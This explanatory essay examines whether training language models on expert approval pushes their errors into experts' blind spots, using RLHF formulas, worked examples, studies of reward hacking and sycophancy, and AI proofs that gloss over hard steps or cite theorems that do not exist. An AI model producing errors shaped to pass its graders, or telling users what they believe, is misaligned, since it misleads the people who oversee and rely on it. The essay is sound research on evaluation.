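# Whether training AI against expert graders moves its errors to where experts do not see them

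## How expert judgments become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. After this stage, a model can continue a bad advice column as fluently as a medical textbook. To turn it into an assistant, developers then have people or other models judge its answers, and train it to give more of the kinds of answers that are judged well. The best-known method of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *grader* is any person or model whose judgment of an answer developers use to train or evaluate another model.

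Early on, most graders were crowd workers with no training in the subject. Increasingly they are doctors, lawyers and engineers, who should catch errors that would fool a layperson. But training rewards whatever the grader approves, and experts approve some wrong answers too. Expert grading might therefore remove the errors that fool people, or it might leave a smaller set that experts in particular miss. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would train the same model once with novice graders and once with experts, then compare the remaining errors. The evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires understanding what happens to a grader's judgment before it reaches the model.

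### From judgments to a changed model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the RLHF pipeline. Developers collect human evaluations of a model's answers and train a separate *reward model* to imitate those evaluations. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

The evaluations are often comparisons. A grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such picks into a score r for any single answer, and the usual way is to assume that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

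P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being picked by a grader. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these percentages fit the picks that graders made. Those picks contain very little of a grader's reasoning. If a cardiologist rejects answer A because of one wrong dose, the record shows only that the cardiologist preferred B to A, with no mention of the dose.

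Rubrics keep more of the reasoning. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often the work of experts, against which a grader scores an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, each c is a criterion, w is its weight, and s is the answer's score on it. The expert chooses the criteria and their weights. A language model typically judges whether a particular answer meets each criterion.

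The model writes several answers to each question (eight in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026), and the judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Because only differences in score matter, the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score, however bad they are. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which limits how much training can change the model to raise its score.

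### One answer, three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that the word "reward" can refer to. *True reward* is what the developer wants, such as correctness. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do for every answer. *Human judgment* is the verdict an individual grader gives in the time available. *Proxy reward* is the score used in training, produced by a reward model or judge as a cheap substitute for human judgment.

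In an invented case, a 68-year-old who takes ramipril (a blood-pressure drug) and a diuretic asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for two weeks for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, up to 1,200 mg a day, with food. It adds that ibuprofen can make blood-pressure drugs less effective and that a doctor should look at the knee if it swells. Nearly all of this is sound, but the chatbot should not have said yes, because the three drugs together can injure the kidneys, a risk it doesn't mention.

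So the true reward is low, say 0. The human judgment comes from a physician who has four minutes to review the answer. The physician finds a correct dose, a relevant interaction and a sensible referral, and approves it, but would have rejected it given an hour and a drug-interaction checker. Suppose the proxy reward comes from a judge model that applies a rubric for painkiller questions: 3 points for stating the maximum dose, 5 for warning about the patient's other medicines, and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. The sentence about blood-pressure drugs earns the 5 points, and the answer earns the other 5 as well, for a score of 10 out of 10.

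Suppose the model also writes a safer answer, which advises against ibuprofen because of the kidneys, suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives, and says when to see a doctor. It scores 7 because it gives no maximum dose, having told the patient not to take the drug. The two answers average 8.5, so training pushes the model toward the higher-scoring one, which could hurt the patient. This is a small example of *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward goes up while the true reward stays flat or falls. A physician writing a rubric for this particular patient would probably include the kidneys. That would close the gap between the judge and the physician, but not the gap between the physician's four-minute judgment and the truth.

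The same distinction helps in interpreting published results. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. This result measures human judgment, and it supports a conclusion about true reward to the extent that the panel could see the errors. OpenAI's automated monitors, which don't rely on the panel but are also a proxy, flagged factual problems in health responses 71% less often than two months before.

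### Why laboratories pay for experts

AI companies turned to experts partly because approval from ordinary raters was no longer enough. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 (2026) republished in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, describes chatbots that ratings had made good at sounding smart but that were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, while a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test. To create tests for this kind of work, AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict, detailed criteria for good work in their fields. On one project, hundreds of people took hours per task to write a question a user might ask, an ideal answer, and an exhaustive list of what made that answer ideal.

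AI companies' hiring has shifted towards experts. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people who had been labelling data for its chatbot Grok. In an internal email quoted in Gulf News's *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, xAI explained the layoffs as a shift from generalist "AI tutors" to specialists. It also announced a plan to increase its specialist team tenfold. By April 2026 the start-up Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

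### What makes a grader an expert

An *expert grader* has professional or research-level competence in the subject of the answer. Competence alone doesn't determine what a grader will catch, because equally qualified graders may examine answers for very different lengths of time. Wen and colleagues, whose trained models misled their evaluators, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. The expert graders in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI evaluation of AI work in 44 occupations, took over an hour on average for each comparison.

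Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts do better with more time, although it concerns writing answers, not grading them. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, answers that physicians wrote with deliberation scored higher than both the answers physicians had given online and those of the best language model. If time to think improves doctors' answers, it presumably also helps them find more errors when they grade.

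A description of an expert grader should include the grader's subject knowledge, time and tools. A specialist with three minutes and no references may check less than a generalist with a day and a library. A *blind spot* is a class of errors that a given kind of grader usually approves with the time and tools available. Missing the kidney risk could be a blind spot of physicians who have four minutes but not of physicians in general, and a developer could shrink it by paying for more of their time.

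### Where expertise enters and where it drops out

Experts label particular answers with verdicts, write rubrics, and audit samples of answers or of a judge's scores after the fact. OpenAI's health work includes all three in some form. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI describes the rubrics mainly as a way to measure progress, but its executives also say that physicians help train the health features, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*.

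Experts cost too much to grade every answer during training. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Ten thousand legal questions with eight answers each make 80,000 answers, and at an hour per answer, grading them all once would cost $32 million. A cheaper model has to grade in the experts' place, and this substitution can lose much of their expertise.

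Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grading model to compare pieces of work as their experts would. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time on average, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A coin toss would get 50% on this measure, so the model captured about three quarters of the agreement above chance. The model had no internet access and could run only Python. It was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when the work came from capable OpenAI models. Over thousands of answers, a grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes tied to its tools or to which model produced the work do not, because they push in the same direction every time.

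The headline figures look better in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. Thirteen reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with a median of 83% and a range of 66% to 96%. The agreement rate depends heavily on which expert counts as the reference. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

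The direction of the disagreement also matters, because a lenient judge rewards errors that the expert would have stopped. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether the model's reply dealt properly with what was missing. On 50 replies, four model judges passed between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%, so not every judge was more lenient than both, and the sample is small. But on the 28 replies to clinical questions where the cut had removed relevant information, the gap between the judges and the human consensus widened from 21 points to 29.

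Building a judge specially for the job helps. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, a purpose-built judge scored 0.826 out of 1 for agreement with physicians' rubric gradings, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. All three judges in the comparison agreed less with the more senior group of physicians than with a group in which 80 of 90 were residents. The differences are small (0.01 to 0.04) and may arise because senior doctors grade less uniformly.

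Some of a judge's knowledge is also lost when a model is trained on its verdicts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Where the grader knew the right answers, its knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions. A grader's doubts about a whole kind of question had a far larger effect. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When asked about former states that were not in its training questions, the model trained on those verdicts refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known. It had kept most of this knowledge, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when "I don't know" was blocked.

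Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that the grader is absent when the model answers a new question. The model carries over whatever it can recognise in the question or in the form of its own answer. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. The experiments used model judges and short factual questions, so the numbers may not hold for physicians grading paragraphs of advice. If the pattern holds, a physician who rejects the ibuprofen answer teaches the model little about drug interactions in general. The model might instead learn to add a warning whenever a patient lists medicines, and a grader working quickly could easily mistake that habit for knowledge.

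### Three claims to keep apart

People who worry about expert grading can mean quite different things by it. Made-up numbers for 1,000 answers help to separate two of them:

| | Wrong answers | Of these, in the experts' blind spot | Blind-spot share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| After training, mix changes only | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| After training, net rise | 80 | 60 | 75% |

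A *change in the mix of errors* means that a larger share of the remaining errors is in the graders' blind spot. This is the weakest claim, and it can hold even when the model gets much better. In the middle row, for example, the user encounters fewer than half as many errors, but the model is harder to check after training because the same experts now miss half of the errors that remain.

A *net rise in blind-spot errors* means that these errors make up a larger share of all answers after training than before. Removing visible errors isn't enough to cause a net rise. Something has to favour the blind-spot error over a correct answer, as the painkiller rubric did. Total errors can fall even as blind-spot errors rise, so an accuracy score won't reveal the rise. To show it, someone who doesn't share the blind spot has to count these errors before and after training.

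The strongest claim is that training creates new kinds of error. For example, a model might start to invent guideline citations because graders trust answers that cite guidelines. This is hard to establish, because an error that occurs once in ten thousand answers would probably not appear in a sample of a hundred taken before training. It could then look new when training had only made it more common. Still, each training step changes which answers are likely, and the next step chooses among those. After many steps, a model can write things its original version would practically never have written, even though each step only chose among answers the model could already give.

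## How selecting for approval changes which errors remain

Training on approval works like a repeated filter that changes the mix of answers a model gives. In a simplified version, a model writes 1,000 answers to a medical question, graders approve some of them, and the developer trains the model to produce each kind of answer in the proportion found among the approved ones.

Suppose that 400 of the answers are correct, 300 contain obvious errors, 200 contain errors that only experts catch, and 100 contain errors that experts miss too. Novices and experts both approve every correct answer. Novices approve 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 90% of the answers with either of the other two kinds of error. Experts approve 2% of the answers with obvious errors, 20% of those with errors that only experts catch, and 90% of those with errors that experts miss too.

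| | Model writes | Novices approve | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Obvious errors | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| Errors only experts catch | 200 | 180 | 40 |
| Errors experts also miss | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of the column | 60% | 42.9% | 25.4% |
| Expert-missed errors, as a share of wrong answers | 16.7% | 30% | 66.2% |

The experts are clearly the better graders here, but errors in their blind spot make up 66% of the wrong answers they approved, compared with 30% for novices. Both groups approved the same 90 of these errors. The experts' share is higher only because they rejected 164 other wrong answers that novices would have approved. If the experts had caught every error outside their blind spot, the share would have been 100%, and only 18.4% of the approved answers would have been wrong. For any grader with a blind spot, the share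 rises as the grader catches more of the other errors, so a rising share is no reason to go back to novices.

Selecting for approval makes the model harder to check. Experts would have missed 23% of the wrong answers before selection, but they will miss about 66% of those that remain. A hospital that hires physicians to audit the chatbot could easily put too much trust in a clean result, because the audit repeats a check the answers have already passed.

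Blind-spot errors have also become more common among all answers, rising from 10% to 16.8% (90 out of 536). So their share can rise even when graders don't prefer them to correct answers. When the rejected answers disappear, each remaining kind of answer makes up a larger share of the total, including blind-spot errors. This only happens when the obvious errors and the blind-spot errors are rival answers to the same question, because training compares answers to one question at a time. If the model's obvious errors were all about painkillers and its blind-spot errors all about anaesthetics, removing the obvious errors would only make correct answers about painkillers more common.

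The rise in this example is also temporary. Experts approve 90% of the blind-spot errors but 100% of the correct answers, and this small difference compounds if the developer repeats the selection. Blind-spot errors then fall below 10% of all answers by the eighth round and to about 3% by the twentieth.

### When blind-spot errors gain on correct answers

Let b be the share of blind-spot errors that graders approve, and c the share of correct answers they approve. Each round multiplies the number of blind-spot errors by b and the number of correct answers by c. After k rounds, the ratio between them is

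B(k) / C(k) = B(0) / C(0) × (b / c)^k

The example starts with 100 blind-spot errors and 400 correct answers, a ratio of 0.25 errors per correct answer. If experts approve 95% of the blind-spot errors and 85% of the correct answers, the ratio rises to 2.31 after twenty rounds. If they approve both at the same rate, it stays at 0.25 however long training lasts. If they approve 75% of the blind-spot errors and 85% of the correct answers, it falls to about 0.02 after twenty rounds. The formula doesn't include obvious errors, so a grader's skill at catching them doesn't affect this ratio.

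The harmful case looks good for a while. Here it is with the other errors included, which experts approve at the same rates as before (2% and 20%):

| Rounds of selection | Answers experts approve | Correct answers | Blind-spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 57% | 43% |
| 20 | 92% | 30% | 70% |

For two rounds, approval and correctness rise together, because most of the change comes from removing errors that experts can see. After that, approval keeps rising slowly while correctness falls sharply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Approval was a good measure at the start because the model made errors that experts could see, but selection removed those errors. Researchers have fitted curves to similar rises and falls in real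 training, but a developer who sees only the approval column cannot tell that it would be best to stop after round two.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training with a checker that makes mistakes. In their model, wrong answers die out as long as the checker approves a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, and its mistakes only slow the process down. If it approves a larger share of the wrong answers, they take over. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the checker's verdicts.

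But their analysis uses a single false positive rate for all wrong answers, whereas experts with a blind spot approve wrong answers inside it more often than those outside it. In the table above, experts begin by approving 85% of correct answers and 23.5% of wrong ones, a difference of 61.5 points. After two rounds, nearly all the remaining errors are in the blind spot, so the experts approve 89% of wrong answers and the difference is about −4 points. The experts are no worse at judging either kind of error than before, but the mix of errors has changed. A developer who measured their accuracy only once, on the untrained model's answers, would miss this decline.

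### The same condition in real training

Developers don't usually filter in rounds like this. As in the methods described earlier, they raise the reward while subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the answer probabilities that such training would reach if it worked perfectly:

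π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we divide the probability of the blind-spot error by that of the correct answer, leaving the starting ratio times exp((r_B − r_C) / β), where r_B is the reward for the error and r_C is the reward for the correct answer. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, this is the filtering formula with k = 1/β, so twenty rounds of filtering correspond to a β of 0.05. Real rewards are on other scales, so the ratio will change at a different speed, but the direction of the change still depends on which answer gets the higher reward.

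A stronger penalty limits the damage. With β at 0.5, equivalent to two rounds, the ratio in the harmful case rises only from 0.25 to 0.31. But the penalty limits the removal of obvious errors just as much.

The analysis so far has assumed, unrealistically, that every blind-spot error has the same chance of approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a class of answers with varying rewards becomes more common if its average value of exp(r/β) is higher than the average for all other answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but with a weak one, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest.

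Suppose experts approve 95% of the most persuasive tenth of blind-spot errors and 70% of the rest. Their average approval rate for blind-spot errors is 72.5%, well below the 85% for correct answers, so selecting for approval would seem to reduce these errors. The ratio of blind-spot errors to correct answers does fall at first, from 0.25 to 0.11 after ten rounds. By then, most of the remaining blind-spot errors are the persuasive ones, and the ratio rises to 0.24 after twenty rounds and 2.1 after forty. An average false positive rate can't rule out this increase, even if someone measures it separately for the blind spot.

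Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts how selection changes a model's errors. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on the questions where agreeing scored higher, and reduced it on the others. The judges were reward models rather than experts, and the test covered only one kind of error, *sycophancy* (telling users what they already believe). Still, it's good evidence that the sign of the gap determines whether selection increases or reduces an error, and that the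 gap can favor the error quite often.

### Why experts might approve correct answers less often

Selecting for approval makes a blind-spot error more common relative to the correct answer only if graders approve the error more often. Failing to notice it is not enough. It may seem odd that experts would approve an error more often than a correct answer.

One possible reason is that a correct answer may be conditional, and an expert looking for a clear recommendation may mark it down. For example, whether someone can safely take a drug may depend on a kidney test they haven't had. A correct answer can also surprise an expert. If a treatment guideline changed last month, the up-to-date answer looks like a mistake to a physician who learnt the old one. Shapira and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for ordinary raters, who may favour a reply because it matches a misconception they share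 with the user.

Checking several drugs against one another also takes more text and computing than quoting a standard dose. If the developer deducts points for length or cuts off long answers, the correct answer loses part of its reward whatever the expert thinks of it. These reasons are plausible, but their strength probably varies a lot between subjects.

An expert who can't tell two answers apart does less harm. If they approve both equally often, or pick each half the time in comparisons, training doesn't change the expected proportion of each answer. The actual proportions still drift a little by chance at every step, because training uses only a few answers per question. Without a penalty to pull them back, they can drift until the model gives only one of the answers. A model that starts with one wrong answer for every four correct ones could end up always wrong on a fifth of such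 questions and always right on the rest. Its accuracy would be unchanged, but asking it the same question twice would no longer expose the error.

Experts are probably rarely perfectly indifferent, though, because those who can't judge the substance will rely on something else, such as how confident or well organised the answer is. A preference of one percentage point (86% against 85%) raises the ratio from 0.25 to only 0.32 after twenty rounds, but to 2.6 after two hundred. So the amount of optimization matters as much as the size of the preference.

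Comparisons also work in the experts' favour in one way, because the usual reward model averages the log-odds of winning, which gives near-certain verdicts a lot of weight. Suppose wrong answers beat correct ones 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but in the tenth the expert spots the error and rejects the wrong answer 999 times out of 1,000. The wrong answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is lower than that of the correct answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal occurs for a reward model with unlimited data. A real reward model would need a great many comparisons to learn how lopsided the odds were in the tenth pairing.

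Random grading mistakes do surprisingly little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports models' best scores on programming tests when their checker made mistakes at various rates. With 5% of wrong programs approved and 5% of correct ones rejected, the best score was 0.892. With half of the wrong programs approved, it was 0.878. These are the peaks of single training runs, so small differences mean little, but a 50% false positive rate was evidently not disastrous. A checker that errs at random approves a wrong program one time and rejects it the next, so no particular error builds up an advantage. A checker with a blind spot approves the same errors every time, which gives those errors a consistent advantage.

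What counts as an error the expert misses also depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect checkers, points out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. An expert who reads only the conclusion will approve such answers as readily as soundly reasoned ones.

### Amplified errors and new errors

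The changes described so far are all reweighting, in which training changes how often the model makes errors it could already make. Rad and colleagues note that in their model, an answer with zero starting probability stays at zero because it is never produced and so cannot be rewarded.

Reweighting can still make a very rare error common enough to look new. If experts approve an error 95% of the time and the correct answer 85% of the time, an error that starts out 10,000 times rarer than the correct answer becomes as common as it after about 83 rounds.

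Selecting for approval can't directly reinforce much rarer errors, because graders can't reward an error they never see. A language model gives practically every possible text some tiny probability, so "zero" here means too rare to turn up during training. If the model writes 80,000 answers in training, a one-in-a-million error has only an 8% chance of appearing even once.

But training a neural network on one question also changes its answers to others, as with the long answers in Yue and Vance's experiments, because the network doesn't store a separate probability for each answer. The invented guideline citations mentioned earlier could arise this way. If graders reward citations where a relevant guideline exists, the model may also start citing guidelines where none exists, even if no grader has ever seen or approved an invented citation. The ratio formula can't predict such errors because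 it covers only the answers that graders select among.

A developer who still has the starting model can investigate whether training amplified an existing error or combined habits into a new one. They can take a false claim from the trained model's answer and compute, without sampling, how likely the starting model was to make it at that point. A probability of one in ten thousand would suggest amplification, while one in a billion would suggest a new combination.

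### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Selection of this kind has happened outside training, in the making of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for AI models, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers wanted questions that AI couldn't answer, so they tried each submission on leading models first. According to their article in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped narrow these down to 6,000 candidates, from which the public set came.

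A question can stump a model because it is too hard or because the specialist's own answer is wrong, in which case a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer, and that models almost never gave that same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass the difficulty filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 survivors. The 5% is invented, and people may have tried the same question several times, but the example shows how a low error rate can become a high one. The filter passes every faulty question but only one in seven sound ones, so the ratio of faulty to sound questions rises sevenfold in a single round.

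The expert reviewers were the main safeguard against this. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a review took three to five minutes. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, later compared those answers with published research and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues give lower figures, putting expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. Even the lowest of these figures is high for questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. However, disagreement isn't proof of error,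 and the sources don't give the error rate for questions that the models answered "correctly", which we would need to tell how much the filter contributed.

The original filter kept questions that models failed. The experts who later rechecked the exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026) could instead treat a failure by several strong models as a reason to examine the answer key again.

### Road audits and jobs for relatives

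People also adapt to what an expert checks. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with government money. In some villages he raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100%, and told the villagers before construction began. To measure theft without relying on the auditors, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and surveyors to record local prices and wages. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

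The share of spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in the audited villages. This difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058), and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. When Olken included the smaller works that villages built alongside the roads, the difference was about 9 points in every version.

The auditors checked the accounts and inspected the roads, but not whether the workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These effects are large, since only 30% of households had such work. Audits appear to have reduced one kind of corruption and increased another that the auditors weren't looking for.

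Officials facing an audit may have hired relatives simply because they wanted workers they could trust. Olken tested this by looking at villagers with many social ties, who should also be reliable, and found no significant increase in hiring among them. He calls the evidence for nepotism suggestive but not definitive. It's also unclear how much of the audits' benefit the nepotism cancelled out, because a job for a cousin who does the work costs the village less than stolen gravel.

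The officials could work out in advance what the auditors would check, but a model doesn't need to predict what its grader will check. Selection rewards whatever the grader approves, whether or not anything in the model represents the grader's habits.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In randomly chosen villages, some with the extra audits and some without, he handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. This raised attendance by about 40%. Missing wages fell from 36.9% to 18.0%, although this estimate is imprecise. Missing materials hardly changed (20.9% and 22.1%), and because materials were most of the cost, the total barely moved. Villagers' lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because their suspicions of corruption tracked overpriced materials better than missing wages. The wages, however, were owed to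 them personally.

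## What experts look for and what they pass over

The auditors in Indonesia had a fairly fixed set of things to check, but an expert who grades an AI's answer has more freedom. Even with a rubric, experts have to decide how closely to check each part, and they rarely have time to check everything closely. In fields as different as radiology and mathematics, they seem to start with a quick impression of the whole and then examine a few places closely. They can miss an error because nothing about the answer made them suspicious, or because it is in a step they didn't choose to check.

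*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes two kinds of thinking that radiologists switch between as they work. They recognise some abnormalities at once, as familiar patterns. When they don't recognise a pattern, they reason more slowly and deliberately. If graders read text in the same way, they start checking slowly only when something looks unfamiliar or wrong, so they may never check an error that looks right.

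### The smell of a proof

Referees of mathematics papers often don't check a proof line by line unless the result is especially important, Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. In principle, a reader can check every step against the rules of logic, which should make mathematicians hard to fool, but new papers in some fields run to more than a hundred pages. Referees rely instead on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of a proof, an impression of how convincing it is that experienced mathematicians form well before they have checked the steps. A proof smells good if it gives the reader a sense of why the result is true, and of which parts are key and which are routine.

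Mathematicians have some good reasons to judge a proof by their general impression of it. A wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the overall strategy makes sense, someone can probably fix the error. Mathematicians with poor intuition also tend to make enough superficial mistakes that a reader becomes suspicious before checking the proof carefully.

How closely mathematicians check an argument also depends on what they already believe. Klowden and Tao write that plausible arguments often get very little checking, while surprising claims meet heavy scepticism, even when they turn out to be correct. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Others found a subtle flaw in his argument, and he withdrew the claim. An equally subtle flaw in a proof of something everyone already believed could easily have lasted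 longer. If graders behave the same way, they will check an error that fits their expectations less closely than a correct answer that doesn't.

Missing steps are especially easy to overlook. In a 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao gives an example from his own work. He and four colleagues spent two months on a hard problem about differential equations and thought they had solved it. While they were writing up the proof, one of them noticed that a step required estimates for thirteen terms, but their notes contained only twelve. The thirteenth turned out to be worse than the other twelve put together. They eventually solved the problem with a different approach, but it took them two years. All five were specialists checking an argument they wanted to get right, but the gap contained no visible mistake for them to notice.

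### When polished writing stops being a sign

Experts can judge human authors' work by smell because people who reason badly usually also write badly. Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also emphasise the wrong things when writing, but that "AI has broken that signal."

An example with invented numbers shows how much clumsiness can help an expert screen out wrong proofs. Suppose people submit 100 proofs, half of them wrong, and that 40 of the wrong proofs are clumsy but only 5 of the correct ones are. An expert who rejects every clumsy proof on sight keeps 55, of which 10 are wrong (18%). Now suppose a model submits 100 equally polished proofs, half of them wrong. The expert rejects none on sight, so 50% of the proofs they keep are wrong. The expert is as able to find a faulty step as before, but someone used to polished proofs being right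 four times out of five will probably check fewer steps than these proofs need.

In the podcast, Tao attributes the polish partly to reinforcement learning, which has trained models to produce text that looks correct. He says the remaining errors are often very subtle, yet stupid once you find them, and that no human would have made them. Klowden and Tao's example is the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Mathematicians unlearn such ideas early in their education, so an expert reading a sophisticated argument has little reason to look for them.

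This is testimony from an expert who has read a lot of AI-generated mathematics, rather than a measurement. Tao can describe only the errors that he or others eventually found, so we can't learn from it how often experts miss such errors. The cause is also uncertain. A model trained only to predict the text of mathematical papers would already write in the style of people who know what they are doing, before any grader had judged its answers. Klowden and Tao's remark that models are designed to produce output that looks as close as possible to correct human proofs fits this explanation just as well. If this explanation is right, the polished errors were there before training on graders' approval, which may have preserved or increased them.

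### OpenAI's proof of problem 2

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own unpublished research. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could spend a week trying to solve ten problems. The organisers tried language models and got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Several of the proofs that other people sent in looked credible until experts examined them.

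OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, with limited human supervision and some feedback from experts. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several others still under review. OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

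OpenAI doesn't say whether its outside experts had approved this particular proof, so we can't say it fooled them. But OpenAI had access to expert advice and was still fairly confident in a wrong proof, and wider scrutiny corrected the mistake within a week. OpenAI's procedure also included some selection for approval. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts, and for some they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. If people choose the attempt that looks most convincing, any wrong proof that survives will tend to be convincing, even without any training.

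### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

The second round was much more controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, built by university teams, that call publicly available models many times. The systems produced 39 proofs instead of 40 because of a technical fault. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Each proof had two or three referees, so each referee had about three or four proofs to read, with roughly half a day for each. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, by comparison, spent a few minutes per question.

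The editors judged 17 of the 39 proofs essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. The 17 proofs covered seven of the ten problems.

The referees repeatedly found that the proofs went through routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some proofs asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. For problem 8, its proof was generally lucid but spent a long time on easy material and dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph.

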